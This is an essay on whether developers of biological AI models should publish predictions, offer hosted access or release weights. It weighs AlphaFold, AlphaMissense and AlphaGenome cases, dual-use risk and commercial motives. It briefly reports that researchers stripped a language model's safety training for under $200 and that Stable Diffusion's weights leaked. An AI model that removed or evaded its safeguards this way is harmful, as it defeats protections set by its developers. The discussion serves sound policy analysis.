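# Releasing AI outputs or releasing AI models: scientific benefit and misuse risk

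## What can be released: weights, access and outputs

The developer of a scientific AI model can publish results the model has already produced, let other people send it inputs, or publish the model itself. These options differ in how much they benefit science and how much capability they make available for misuse.

In September 2023 Google DeepMind put a table of about 216 million predictions online for anyone to download, but it did not publish AlphaMissense, the trained model that produced them. Each row takes one human protein, swaps one of its building blocks for another, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the swap is to cause disease. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases*, the table covers every such swap in more than 19,000 proteins. A geneticist can look up any of these swaps in seconds, but the table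 has no rows for mouse proteins or for combinations of two swaps in the same protein. Geneticists studying those cases could at least try them as new inputs if they had the trained model on their own computers.

It withheld the weights, the numbers inside a model that are set by training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model and modify it.

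### Proteins and predicted structures

Proteins build bone, skin and hair, and repair damaged DNA, and some are antibodies, as Science News' *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024) explains. Each protein is a string of smaller molecules called amino acids, which generally come in 20 kinds, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). Biologists call each position on the string a residue. The string folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do.

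Biologists can quickly read a protein's amino acid sequence, but finding its folded shape by experiment takes specialised equipment and a lot of time. As a result, they know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have solved structures for only a small fraction. Cambiotraining's *Introduction to protein structure prediction* gives this gap as the reason for predicting structures. A structure-prediction model computes the folded shape from the amino acid sequence. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. In 2022 the company expanded a public database of AlphaFold's predictions to more than 200 million structures, when experiments had produced about 190,000, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

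Other models predict the effects of changes to proteins (AlphaMissense) or to DNA (AlphaGenome). DNA is the four-letter code that holds a cell's instructions for making proteins and for switching genes on and off. All of these are biological AI models, meaning they are trained mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. General language models, which are trained mostly on text, are a separate category.

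### The forms of release

The parts of a model can be shared separately. Gitter (2025), in *Disseminating biological AI models*, a talk to a workshop of the US National Academies, sorted them into software, datasets and model weights, each with its own usual places for sharing. The forms of release below are listed roughly from most to least developer control over the model.

An output release publishes results a model has already produced, such as a database of structures, without the weights. The publisher can choose a set of inputs in advance and run the model on all of them to produce a table of predictions. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) describes such databases as an ordinary way to deploy a biological model, alongside open weights and online interfaces. Users can search the table, copy it and combine it with their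 own data. They can also train another model on it, a practice called distillation. They need very little skill or equipment. Google DeepMind, for example, built the AlphaFold database's website so that researchers who cannot write code could use it. The publisher can correct the current version or stop offering it. It can also attach a licence, but a licence only sets legal limits and cannot technically prevent people from using their copies in other ways.

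Hosted access keeps the model on the developer's servers. Users send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. They can try inputs nobody anticipated, but only in the ways the interface allows. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that users of the simplest hosted services can usually only enter an input and see the output, which limits outside research. Some APIs also let users fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little more on their own examples. The developer can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list all of these as controls that a host keeps. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, supplied much of the thinking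 behind this arrangement by pointing out that software is information people can share, but also a tool they can use without possessing it.

Managed access limits use of a model or dataset to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Its strength depends on whether users reach the model through a hosted service or download it. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw one person's access at any time without affecting other users, whereas people who download a model are checked only once. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because an approved user can send the files to a colleague, though the gate still creates some obstacle. Gitter favours open sharing by default, with controlled-access repositories where a specific biosecurity risk has been identified, but warns that such repositories tend to need active upkeep, whereas well-made open-source software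 needs little or none.

Developers can grant either kind of access in steps. In a staged release, they move from less to more capable versions, or from fewer to more users, with a review between steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected deployers on a restricted API, because at that point the developer can still update or retire every running instance with little disruption.

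Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaMissense alongside the table, but not the trained weights. The notes supplied with the code list the weights among the things not provided. Readers can check how the method works, and those with suitable data, computing power and expertise can train a new version, but nobody can run the original without the weights. The code is as hard to withdraw as anything else on the internet, whereas Google DeepMind can still decide whether to publish the weights later.

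An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can run it privately, examine it, retrain it and pass the result on, all without telling the developer. Open-weight is a looser standard than open source, because many developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. An open-weight model can still be hard to use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a component available and making it accessible, and estimate that running the 405-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 locally takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. That barrier is much lower in biology. Moulange and colleagues report that RoseTTAFold, a popular structure-prediction model, has 130 million parameters, roughly one three-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1.

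Developers often combine these forms of release. Google DeepMind offers AlphaGenome's precomputed predictions on a website, and the model itself through an API, on GitHub for academic use, and on Google's cloud for commercial use.

### A finite table and an open-ended model

A published table of outputs answers only a fixed set of questions chosen by the publisher, while anyone who holds the model can get an answer to any question of the type it handles and can alter the model itself.

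A protein of 300 residues has 19 alternative amino acids at each position, so there are 300 × 19 = 5,700 possible single substitutions. For double substitutions, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of positions and 19 × 19 = 361 ways to fill each pair, which makes 16,190,850 variants. In general, the number of variants with exactly *k* substitutions in a protein of length *L* is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of *L*, multiplied by 19 to the power *k*.

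| Changes made at once | Variants of one 300-residue protein |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,700 |
| 2 | about 16 million |
| 3 | about 31 billion |
| 4 | about 43 trillion |

Single substitutions are easy to publish in full. The 216 million for human proteins fit in one file of about 1.2 gigabytes, going by the file sizes in Bioconductor's *A. Introduction* (2023), a guide to loading the data. Publishing double substitutions would be harder but possible. The same figures imply an average protein length of about 600 residues, and therefore more than a trillion double substitutions across all human proteins, which would take roughly seven terabytes at the same storage per row. Triple substitutions would take at least 26 petabytes (26 million gigabytes). The publisher would also have to run the model for every row, so the practical limit is probably lower than storage alone would allow.

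DNA reaches the limit faster. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*, reports that Google DeepMind built its AlphaGenome table by comparing each letter of a reference human genome with its three possible alternatives. Three billion letters give about 9 billion changes, each with an average of some 27,000 predictions, and the dataset comes to one petabyte. There would be about 4 × 10^19 pairs of changes, over four billion times the number of single changes. The laboratory scored more than 100 million insertions and deletions that population databases had already recorded in people, but did not attempt a complete list.

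All of this stays close to sequences that exist in nature, but someone designing a new protein may be interested in any possible sequence. For a string of only 100 residues there are 20^100 possibilities, or about 10^130, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. No table can hold more than a negligible fraction of these sequences, but a model small enough to run on an ordinary research computer can take any of them as input. The output may be wrong, and it is more likely to be wrong for sequences unlike those in the training data.

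AlphaFold is available both as a database of predicted protein structures and as open code. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which hosts the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, advise visitors whose case the database does not cover to run the code themselves. They add that the code can also predict how several proteins fit together. Outside groups have since contributed their own AlphaFold predictions to the database, including a set for the family of parasites that causes sleeping sickness.

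Releasing weights also lets people alter the model. Someone with a table of outputs can filter or sort it, but someone with the weights can retrain the model for a purpose its developer never intended or remove safeguards the developer added. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter language model with under $200 of computing.

The number of possible outputs also affects safety. The publisher of a table can decide which rows or categories to leave out before anyone sees it. A developer who publishes weights cannot review 10^130 possible outputs in advance, so they have to judge the model from a sample of what it can do and guess what it could do after someone else retrains it.

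### What a developer can take back

Publishing outputs is irreversible because people make copies. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* report that 39,324,993 entries were removed when version 6 replaced version 4, because the catalogue of protein sequences that the database follows had retired them. The website now serves only the current version. The institute still offers the older ones for download, and even if it stopped, it could not delete the copies people had already made.

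Published weights, like other published files, are hard to withdraw. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users but a weak one against motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere. If the developer finds a flaw and issues a repaired version, nobody has to install it. Weights differ from a published table in that people can keep using them to produce new outputs and can combine them with later models and data. The table's contents stay the same, though new tools may make them more useful or more dangerous.

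A developer who hosts a model can repair it once for all users or switch it off, but cannot take back outputs that users have already received. This control also depends on keeping the weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights afterwards, but according to Solaiman they leaked 12 days later. A developer who starts by hosting a model can still publish the weights later, but cannot return to hosting alone once they are public.

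### Dual-use, marginal risk and information hazards

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both benefit and harm. Most useful biology is dual-use to some degree. Moulange and colleagues point out that accurate prediction shortens the laboratory testing needed to develop a biological agent, whether a vaccine or a pathogen. Knowing that a model is dual-use is therefore very little help in deciding whether to release it.

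Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and knowledge already make possible. If an equally accurate model is already free to download, releasing a second one adds little risk, even if its abilities look alarming in isolation. If nothing comparable exists, the same release could add a great deal. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to apply as a measure, and that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each one looks acceptable compared with the one before.

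An information hazard is a risk that arises from true information becoming known. A table of model outputs can therefore be dangerous even without the model. A correct prediction that some change would make a pathogen more harmful is a hazard to the extent that someone could act on it, and it is equally hazardous in a database, a journal or a chat window. Releasing weights poses a further problem, because whoever holds them can generate information that nobody, including the developer, has seen yet.

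### The dispute

Some people argue that developers should release the full model, including its weights. Others would publish the predictions but keep the weights, or offer the model only through hosted, vetted and staged access, and some would also withhold part of the outputs. These four positions reflect three disagreements about fact: how much of the scientific benefit published outputs deliver on their own, how soon others rebuild what a developer withholds, and how much risk released biological models add.

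## The case for releasing the model

Most people who argue for publishing the weights of biological AI models are scientists who build or use such models. Their arguments rely heavily on what they could do with AlphaFold 2, the version behind the public structure database, and what they at first could not do with AlphaFold 3. The newer model, which Google DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs.

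### What outsiders can do with a released model

Outside researchers can check a released model themselves. A developer's accuracy figures come from tests the developer chose and ran, and the model may do worse on other people's tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists such scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that many people had studied where AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails, and that the field learned a lot from those studies about how such systems work.

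AlQuraishi co-founded OpenFold, which rebuilt AlphaFold 2 so that anyone can retrain it. Even when trained only on alpha helices, which are coiled stretches of protein, the rebuilt model could predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, which are flat and pleated. That suggests it had learned something general about folding. But Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational structural biologist, says in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that AlphaFold 2 turned out to memorise structures it had seen and use them to predict similar proteins. Biologists would find a disagreement like this much harder to settle if they could only query the model through a website.

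Researchers cannot check everything about a model from its weights. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights but withheld the training code and some of the training data. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that the OpenFold team wrote its own training code and used four million hours of donated computing to recreate the missing data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that nobody can repeat a model's full training from the weights alone.

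People who hold the model can also run inputs the developer never considered, and as many of them as their computers can handle. Roland Dunbrack, a professor at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, points out that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins can just submit a few jobs to a website, but someone developing new methods has to run predictions in bulk. He credits AlphaFold 2's open code with bulk prediction, specialised servers and new methods for particular types of protein, none of which DeepMind had offered.

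Releasing models also reduces dependence on one company. Drug companies guard their own data, yet they have helped pay for OpenFold because they did not want to rely on Google. Understanding AI estimates that donors have given the project roughly $17 million worth of computing. Split among 37 backers, that costs each one less than licensing a commercial model, and the backers also get early access and a vote on research priorities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people who could never afford to train a model can study and build on one with open weights, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

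Events since 2024 have given this worry more substance. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-discovery system that AlQuraishi likened to a hypothetical AlphaFold 4. The company's 27-page technical report contains little about how the system works, and its president said it had no plans to reveal more. AlQuraishi says in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, "We know nothing of the details." In 2022 a DeepMind spokesperson described AlphaFold 2's licences as irrevocable, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* grant a "revocable" one, so a laboratory that builds years of work on AlphaGenome is relying on the company not to revoke its licence.

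### The AlphaFold 2 decision

In 2020 DeepMind was preparing for CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have only just worked out. DeepMind's staff realised that AlphaFold might do very well and began to ask what harm could follow from sharing it. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how they consulted more than 30 leading figures in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields, because many of the questions lay outside their own expertise.

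DeepMind's staff were cautious at first and considered how AlphaFold might interact with existing and future technologies. Consulting experts made them less worried. They concluded that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because so many practical barriers would remain, though they thought future advances would each need careful evaluation. Many of the experts also argued strongly for free and widespread access, since so many areas of science could use the model.

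DeepMind had considered leaving out the model's low-confidence predictions. The experts also persuaded it to include them and to label each part of a structure with a confidence score, so that biologists could judge for themselves when to use other methods.

An internal review committee then endorsed several releases meant for different users. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code and worked with EMBL-EBI to put predicted structures for every human protein in a public database. Soon afterwards it added an online notebook where anyone could enter a sequence and get a structure without installing anything.

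By September 2022 DeepMind knew of no misuse, but this is only weak evidence of safety. A company is unlikely to hear about misuse of software it has published for people to run in private.

TIME's *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution* reports how Ewan Birney, the director of EMBL-EBI, defended the policy in July 2022, when the database grew to 200 million structures. He considered it far less risky to let anybody find a protein's structure than to let anybody use a drug-discovery algorithm, which might propose toxic molecules. He said the people who might misuse AlphaFold were "likely to be a very small handful", while everyone else would benefit massively from the accumulated knowledge. Even if someone used AlphaFold to design something dangerous, he argued, the scientific community could use the same technology to design antidotes and vaccines.

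Comparing the number of beneficial and harmful users is enough to decide whether to release a model only if each harmful user can do limited damage. If a million people each gain a little from a model and one person uses it to start a pandemic, the harm would outweigh the gains. Birney's argument works well for AlphaFold 2 because it starts from the judgement that structure prediction is a low-hazard capability, but it would be much weaker for a model that could greatly help someone design a pathogen. The reply about antidotes and vaccines also assumes that defenders could develop and distribute them in time.

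At the same briefing, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that open-sourcing was great when possible but no "panacea", and that the community might have to find other ways of giving access to riskier systems.

### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code or the weights. Readers got pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run, and access to AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial use. Each user could make ten predictions a day and had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so a chemist could not enter a newly designed drug. Yet one of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict how proteins bind to potential drugs. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to look for drugs and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, according to Fortune (2024).

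Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Dunbrack, wrote to the journal's editors in protest. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argue that science advances when others can evaluate, use and build on published work, which nobody could do here. Dunbrack had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper for *Nature* and asked for the code several times without getting it. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and researchers would still have too little access to the original to confirm that their version matched it. The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company gaining the standing of a peer-reviewed paper for material they considered suitable for an announcement on its own website.

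They also complained that ten predictions a day were too few to verify the results, and the published methods support this. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets keep improving with more runs from different random starting points, even up to 1,000 runs. The test set contained 71 such complexes. If each request to the server counted as one run, a single user would need 71 × 1,000 / 10 = 7,100 days, or more than 19 years, to repeat the experiment. The company later raised the limit to 20 a day, and it had reached 30 by the time of *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, which obtained its results within minutes. The server worked well for projects like this one, with a modest number of proteins.

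Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* that the journal weighs many factors when deciding whether authors must share code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". When authors don't share it, the editors look for substitutes such as pseudocode. In an editorial on 22 May, the journal added that it wanted to work with private companies because they fund most of the world's research and do not publish it in peer-reviewed journals. AlQuraishi called this a double standard, since journals expect academics to provide their source code.

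DeepMind gave a different reason. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, quotes the remark in the Undark article *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*.

The protest worked quickly. Once the letter had more than 500 signatures, the company announced on X that it would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May. The company released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*. Later that month, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) put a link to the code in the scientific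 record.

This release was narrower than the one in 2021. Anyone could download the code, at first for non-commercial use only and later under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but academics had to apply for the weights. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the notes that accompany the code, the company grants access at its "sole discretion" and aims to answer within two or three working days. Users may run only weights they received directly from Google. Understanding AI reports that the terms also forbid fine-tuning and distillation.

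| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 server, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 weights, from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone, including companies after a licence change | Anyone, for non-commercial work | Approved academics, for non-commercial work |
| Number of predictions | As many as the user can compute | Ten a day | As many as the user can compute |
| Small molecules | None | A fixed list | Any, including new drug candidates |
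| Modifying the model | Allowed | Not possible | No fine-tuning or distillation |

The November release largely resolved the complaint about reproducibility, at least for academics. It did much less for people who wanted to adapt the model or stop depending on Google. By then, several groups had begun building their own versions.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Kohli, speaking for DeepMind, gave the commercial reason for withholding AlphaFold 3. Skipper, speaking for *Nature*, mentioned biosecurity as a general consideration for the journal but did not say that it had decided this case. Johnson looked for a statement from DeepMind citing biosecurity and found only that the company had consulted 50 experts about the model's capabilities and risks. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that those consultations had led the company to conclude that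 the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks, which is an argument for releasing the model.

Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) note in *Response to NIST Request for Information* that DeepMind blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the server as a precaution. But this doesn't show that DeepMind withheld the weights for safety reasons. The terms of the November release fit the commercial reason better, since they allow academics to apply but exclude every drug company, however careful. Vetting applicants does have some safety value, because the company knows who it has given the weights to.

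The two reasons should be kept apart because they call for different behaviour. A developer who thinks a model is dangerous should be able to describe the danger in general terms, and should reconsider if someone else publishes an equally capable model. A developer protecting a drug business has no need to do either. Gitter, who also signed the letter to *Nature*, argued in the April 2025 workshop talk that mixing commercial interests with biosecurity makes the biosecurity risk harder to assess.

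Some researchers already distrust the safety reasons companies give for withholding models. Google DeepMind's scientists wrote in the AlphaMissense paper that they had withheld the weights to "prevent their use in potentially unsafe applications". Curtis and colleagues report that some protein designers doubted safety was the only reason, and that some feared companies would use biosecurity as a pretext for keeping a valuable model to themselves. If that suspicion spreads, researchers may ignore a developer who has found a real hazard.

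### The protein designers' statement

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for views on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, and Curtis and colleagues responded. They belong to the community around Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develops software for predicting and designing proteins. Its director endorsed their response, but it is not the consortium's official position.

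Some advocates of release accept that someone could use these models to threaten public health, deliberately or by accident. They want restrictions to be based on evidence and proportionate to the risk each model adds, given how hard it is to turn a design into a working weapon. They argue that withholding code or weights prevents researchers from reproducing and verifying results, and that hosted access is a poor substitute because some research needs a model's internal workings. They cite, for example, a method that runs AlphaFold in reverse, starting with a desired shape and searching for an amino acid sequence that would fold into it. A user who sees only finished predictions could not do this in the same way.

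Curtis and colleagues also point out that small academic groups build many of these models and may have neither the staff nor the money to vet users for years. If a regulator required vetting, such a group might not share its model with anyone. They therefore ask for outside support wherever access controls are justified, and for controls that still let other researchers develop the model further.

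They also surveyed their community, and 48 to 54 people answered each question. Roughly half had come across at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them. Opinions varied widely on whether safety sometimes justifies restricting access to protein design tools, but most respondents did not find the justifications offered so far credible. The sample was small and self-selected, about three quarters of the answers came from a single conference in Denmark, and many respondents would be hindered by any restriction. Even so, the results suggest that protein designers take the risk more seriously than their criticism of companies might imply.

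The people arguing publicly for openness in this field are also a fairly small group. Johnson wrote the Undark article, co-wrote the response to NIST and gave feedback on Gitter's talk. The thousand signatures on the letter to *Nature* are better evidence of broad support, but the signatories endorsed a narrower claim about what a journal should require of its authors.

### When a release turns out to be a mistake

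The strongest objection to releasing models is that nobody can undo a mistaken release or see what people do with the model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of how well AI agents perform biological tasks with security implications, singles out open-weight models as needing especially careful safeguards for this reason. A developer who learns after release that a model is dangerous can issue a warning, but the warning would also tell malicious users what to look for. Since developers can release a hosted model later but can't take back a released one, it can be better to wait until more is known about a model, even if release looks better on average. But waiting also means forgoing research that people could have done in the meantime.

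Advocates reply that monitoring is less effective in biology than for chatbots. The host of a language model can sometimes recognise a malicious request from its wording. As Curtis and colleagues point out, an amino acid sequence doesn't reliably reveal the user's intent, and a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might submit the same one. This is a good argument against relying on the content of requests, but a host can still check who its users are and notice when one behaves strangely.

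Supporters of release would rather put safeguards at a later stage. A design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, which usually means ordering DNA from a company that can screen the order. Curtis and colleagues want governments to prioritise this screening, and they add that open models help scientists build better screening tools. But they also expect existing tools to become worse at recognising dangerous sequences as protein design improves, and say the most urgent task may be getting companies everywhere to screen at all. A developer deciding today whether to publish weights therefore cannot assume that screening will work.

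Most advocates do not want every model released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Gitter accepts controlled access for models with a known biosecurity risk, but thinks researchers should anticipate when a model would be too dangerous to share even that way, and not do the work at all.

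This position depends on finding the risks in time, and Curtis and colleagues collected examples of developers who had tried. The makers of the genetic model Evo and the protein model ESM3-open removed certain viral sequences from the training data. ESM3-open's makers also compared it with an unfiltered version to see how the removal affected performance. Other developers consulted experts or checked how much of their training data came from dangerous viruses. But Curtis and colleagues found no common method for evaluating biological models, and no developer who had decided beforehand what result would require a safeguard. All of the evaluations they found seem to have begun after the main training run, too late for the foresight Gitter asks for.

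## The case for publishing predictions and withholding the weights

A developer who cannot foresee how others would use a model can still examine and publish the results it has already produced. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaMissense, whose table of scores for human proteins is the best example of an output release made for stated safety reasons. Supporters of this policy argue that the table provides most of the model's medical value with very little of its danger.

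### What AlphaMissense predicts

A missense variant is a change to one letter of DNA that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. According to Google DeepMind, the average person carries more than 9,000 of them. Most are harmless, but some cause diseases such as cystic fibrosis and sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists have seen more than 4 million missense variants in people, but experts have classified only about 2% of them. When a doctor finds an unclassified variant in a sick child, it might explain the illness or have nothing to do with it.

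Google DeepMind built AlphaMissense by training AlphaFold further on a different task, using data on which variants occur in humans and closely related primates. The company labelled common variants as benign, since a seriously harmful change is unlikely to become common, and unseen variants as pathogenic, meaning disease-causing. The second label is crude, but the finished model does more than repeat it. The model rates 57% of the 71 million possible human missense variants, or about 40 million, as likely benign, and well over 30 million of those have never been seen in a person.

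AlphaMissense uses related protein sequences and the location of a change in the protein's folded structure. It also contains a protein language model, which has learned from millions of sequences which ones are plausible. AlphaMissense does not predict how the change would alter the protein's shape or which disease might follow.

Google DeepMind rescaled the model's raw scores to serve as probabilities, using ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their links to disease. EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense* explains that about 8 in 10 variants with a score of 0.8 are likely to be pathogenic. Google DeepMind calls scores below 0.34 "likely benign" and scores above 0.564 "likely pathogenic", which leaves 11% of the 71 million variants in between.

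Other specialists welcomed the model but did not consider it a breakthrough on the scale of AlphaFold. Arne Elofsson, a computational biologist at the University of Stockholm, said in Scientific American's *AI Tool Pinpoints Genetic Mutations That Cause Disease* that it was an advance "but not a gigantic leap forward". Joseph Marsh of the MRC Human Genetics Unit in Edinburgh thought it was probably the best predictor available, and that there was a good chance a better one would appear within two or three years.

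### What Google DeepMind released

Besides the table of 216 million amino acid substitutions, Google DeepMind published a separate set of scores for the 71 million missense variants. The table is larger because most of its substitutions require changing more than one letter of DNA. The company also published an average score for each gene. Cheng, Novati and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense*, found that these averages help identify genes that cells need to survive, including short genes for which older statistical methods have too little data.

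Google DeepMind states in its notes to the released code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaMissense*, that without the weights the code is "not meant to be used for making new predictions". It linked the "potentially unsafe applications" it wanted to prevent with use on species other than humans. The proteins of a virus or bacterium are also strings of amino acids, so the model's input format does not exclude them. Scores for a pathogen's proteins could help vaccine researchers anticipate how the pathogen will evolve, but they could also help someone trying to alter it. AlphaMissense might be less accurate on such proteins, because the company fine-tuned it on human and primate variants.

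Hassabis had suggested a policy of this kind 14 months earlier, when he said riskier systems might need other forms of access. His reason, as TIME reported, was that open-sourcing everything "could enable bad actors". He did not say which systems he meant or how much risk would be too much.

### Why the table suits doctors

The argument for this policy is that doctors and attackers would need different predictions. A doctor reading a patient's genome needs predictions about human proteins, usually for one change at a time, and the published table covers nearly all of these. Someone who wanted to misuse the variant predictor would need predictions about another organism's proteins, which the table doesn't include. Google DeepMind could therefore provide most of the medical benefit without releasing the model's general capability.

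The table also reached doctors and researchers through tools they already used. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB* describes how the institute built the scores into several of its free resources in 2024. In DECIPHER, someone investigating a rare disease sees the AlphaMissense score on the same page as the other evidence about a variant.

A downloadable table also tends to last longer than a website that runs a model on request. *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* (Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues, 2025) reports that many online predictors disappeared after only a few years. It calls free access to scores essential for a predictor to be widely used.

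Outsiders could test AlphaMissense using only its published predictions. Less than six weeks after the release, Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues compared it and 38 other predictors with laboratory measurements of variants' effects in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact* (2023). *Evaluation of enzyme activity predictions for variants of unknown significance* (2024) compared five public tools on one enzyme, arylsulfatase A. AlphaMissense came first, with a correlation of 0.61 between its scores and the measured activity. It was also the only one of the five to beat the best entry in a prediction challenge, though narrowly.

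Other researchers have made the published scores more useful without using the model itself. Clinical geneticists classify a variant by adding up points for different kinds of evidence, and a computer prediction can count for one, two or four points for or against the variant causing disease. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (2026) replaces the thresholds used for the whole genome with thresholds fitted to each gene, and reports how experts' classifications would change. This requires only the published scores and some variants whose effects are known.

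The policy works only if the developer can list the useful inputs in advance and that list leaves out the dangerous ones. Human missense variants meet both conditions unusually well, but nobody can list a protein designer's inputs beforehand. Livesey, Marsh and colleagues consider it "absolutely essential" that users can run a predictor themselves for larger changes, such as several substitutions at once. Someone might also use the published scores to imitate a withheld model, which would weaken the protection.

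### Safety or commercial advantage

Critics suspect that Google DeepMind cited safety to hide a commercial motive for withholding the AlphaMissense weights. Some of the protein designers whose views Curtis and colleagues collected doubted that safety was the only reason, and the company later gave a commercial reason for withholding AlphaFold 3.

The original licence gives the critics some support. According to *File descriptions*, the notes Google DeepMind supplied with the data in 2023, people could use the scores only for non-commercial research. Safety does not explain that restriction, because anyone could download the files, and a score is no more dangerous in a drug company than in a university. Google DeepMind also invited researchers to email if they wanted predictions it had not published. A cautious developer might well handle requests individually, but this offer also covered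 only non-commercial use, which excluded even the most careful company.

Google DeepMind lifted the restriction on the scores in March 2024 but continued to withhold the weights. Giving rivals 216 million scores suggests that it wasn't only trying to deny them an advantage. But a drug company might value the weights far more than the scores, since it could retrain the model on its own data. Google DeepMind has also kept some commercial control over later tables. The Next Web's *Google’s map of every possible DNA typo* (2026) reports that the AlphaGenome Atlas, which draws partly on AlphaMissense, is free for academic use and that commercial access will come through Google Cloud.

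Outsiders can easily misread a company's reasons. In 2022, Hassabis told reporters that DeepMind had made some adjustments after its risk assessment, to be "careful" with viral proteins. A spokesperson later clarified that the company had left viral proteins out for technical reasons, so anyone who had inferred a safety policy from the missing structures would have been at least partly wrong.

Google DeepMind could answer some of the suspicion about why it withheld the weights by describing in general terms what it tested AlphaMissense for and how the model compared with existing tools on non-human proteins. The company might have good reason to leave out the details, so omitting them would prove little. Its access rules would be better evidence, as they were for AlphaFold 3, because rules written for safety would admit a well-vetted drug company and turn away a careless academic.

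It would also help to see what Google DeepMind does with AlphaMissense's weights once other predictors catch up. Molotkov, Mardis and Artomov (2024), in *Making sense of missense*, judged that AlphaMissense performed about as well as other leading predictors. In one comparison they cite, it came second on laboratory data from 36 proteins and third on clinical data. Some other predictors work on any species, according to Livesey and colleagues. If freely available ones match AlphaMissense on the proteins of pathogens, the safety reason for withholding its weights largely disappears. A copy of the code's notes on Ecosyste.ms, made more than two years after the code last changed, still lists the weights as not provided. Google DeepMind no longer maintains the code, so it may simply not have revisited the decision.

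Public evidence shows the company had a commercial interest in the scores in 2023. Its safety reason for withholding the weights is plausible, but nobody outside the company has tested it. The company may have had both motives, and withholding the weights reduces misuse by the same amount whatever the motive. The motive matters more for predicting what the company will do with its next model.

### Proofs from models nobody else can use

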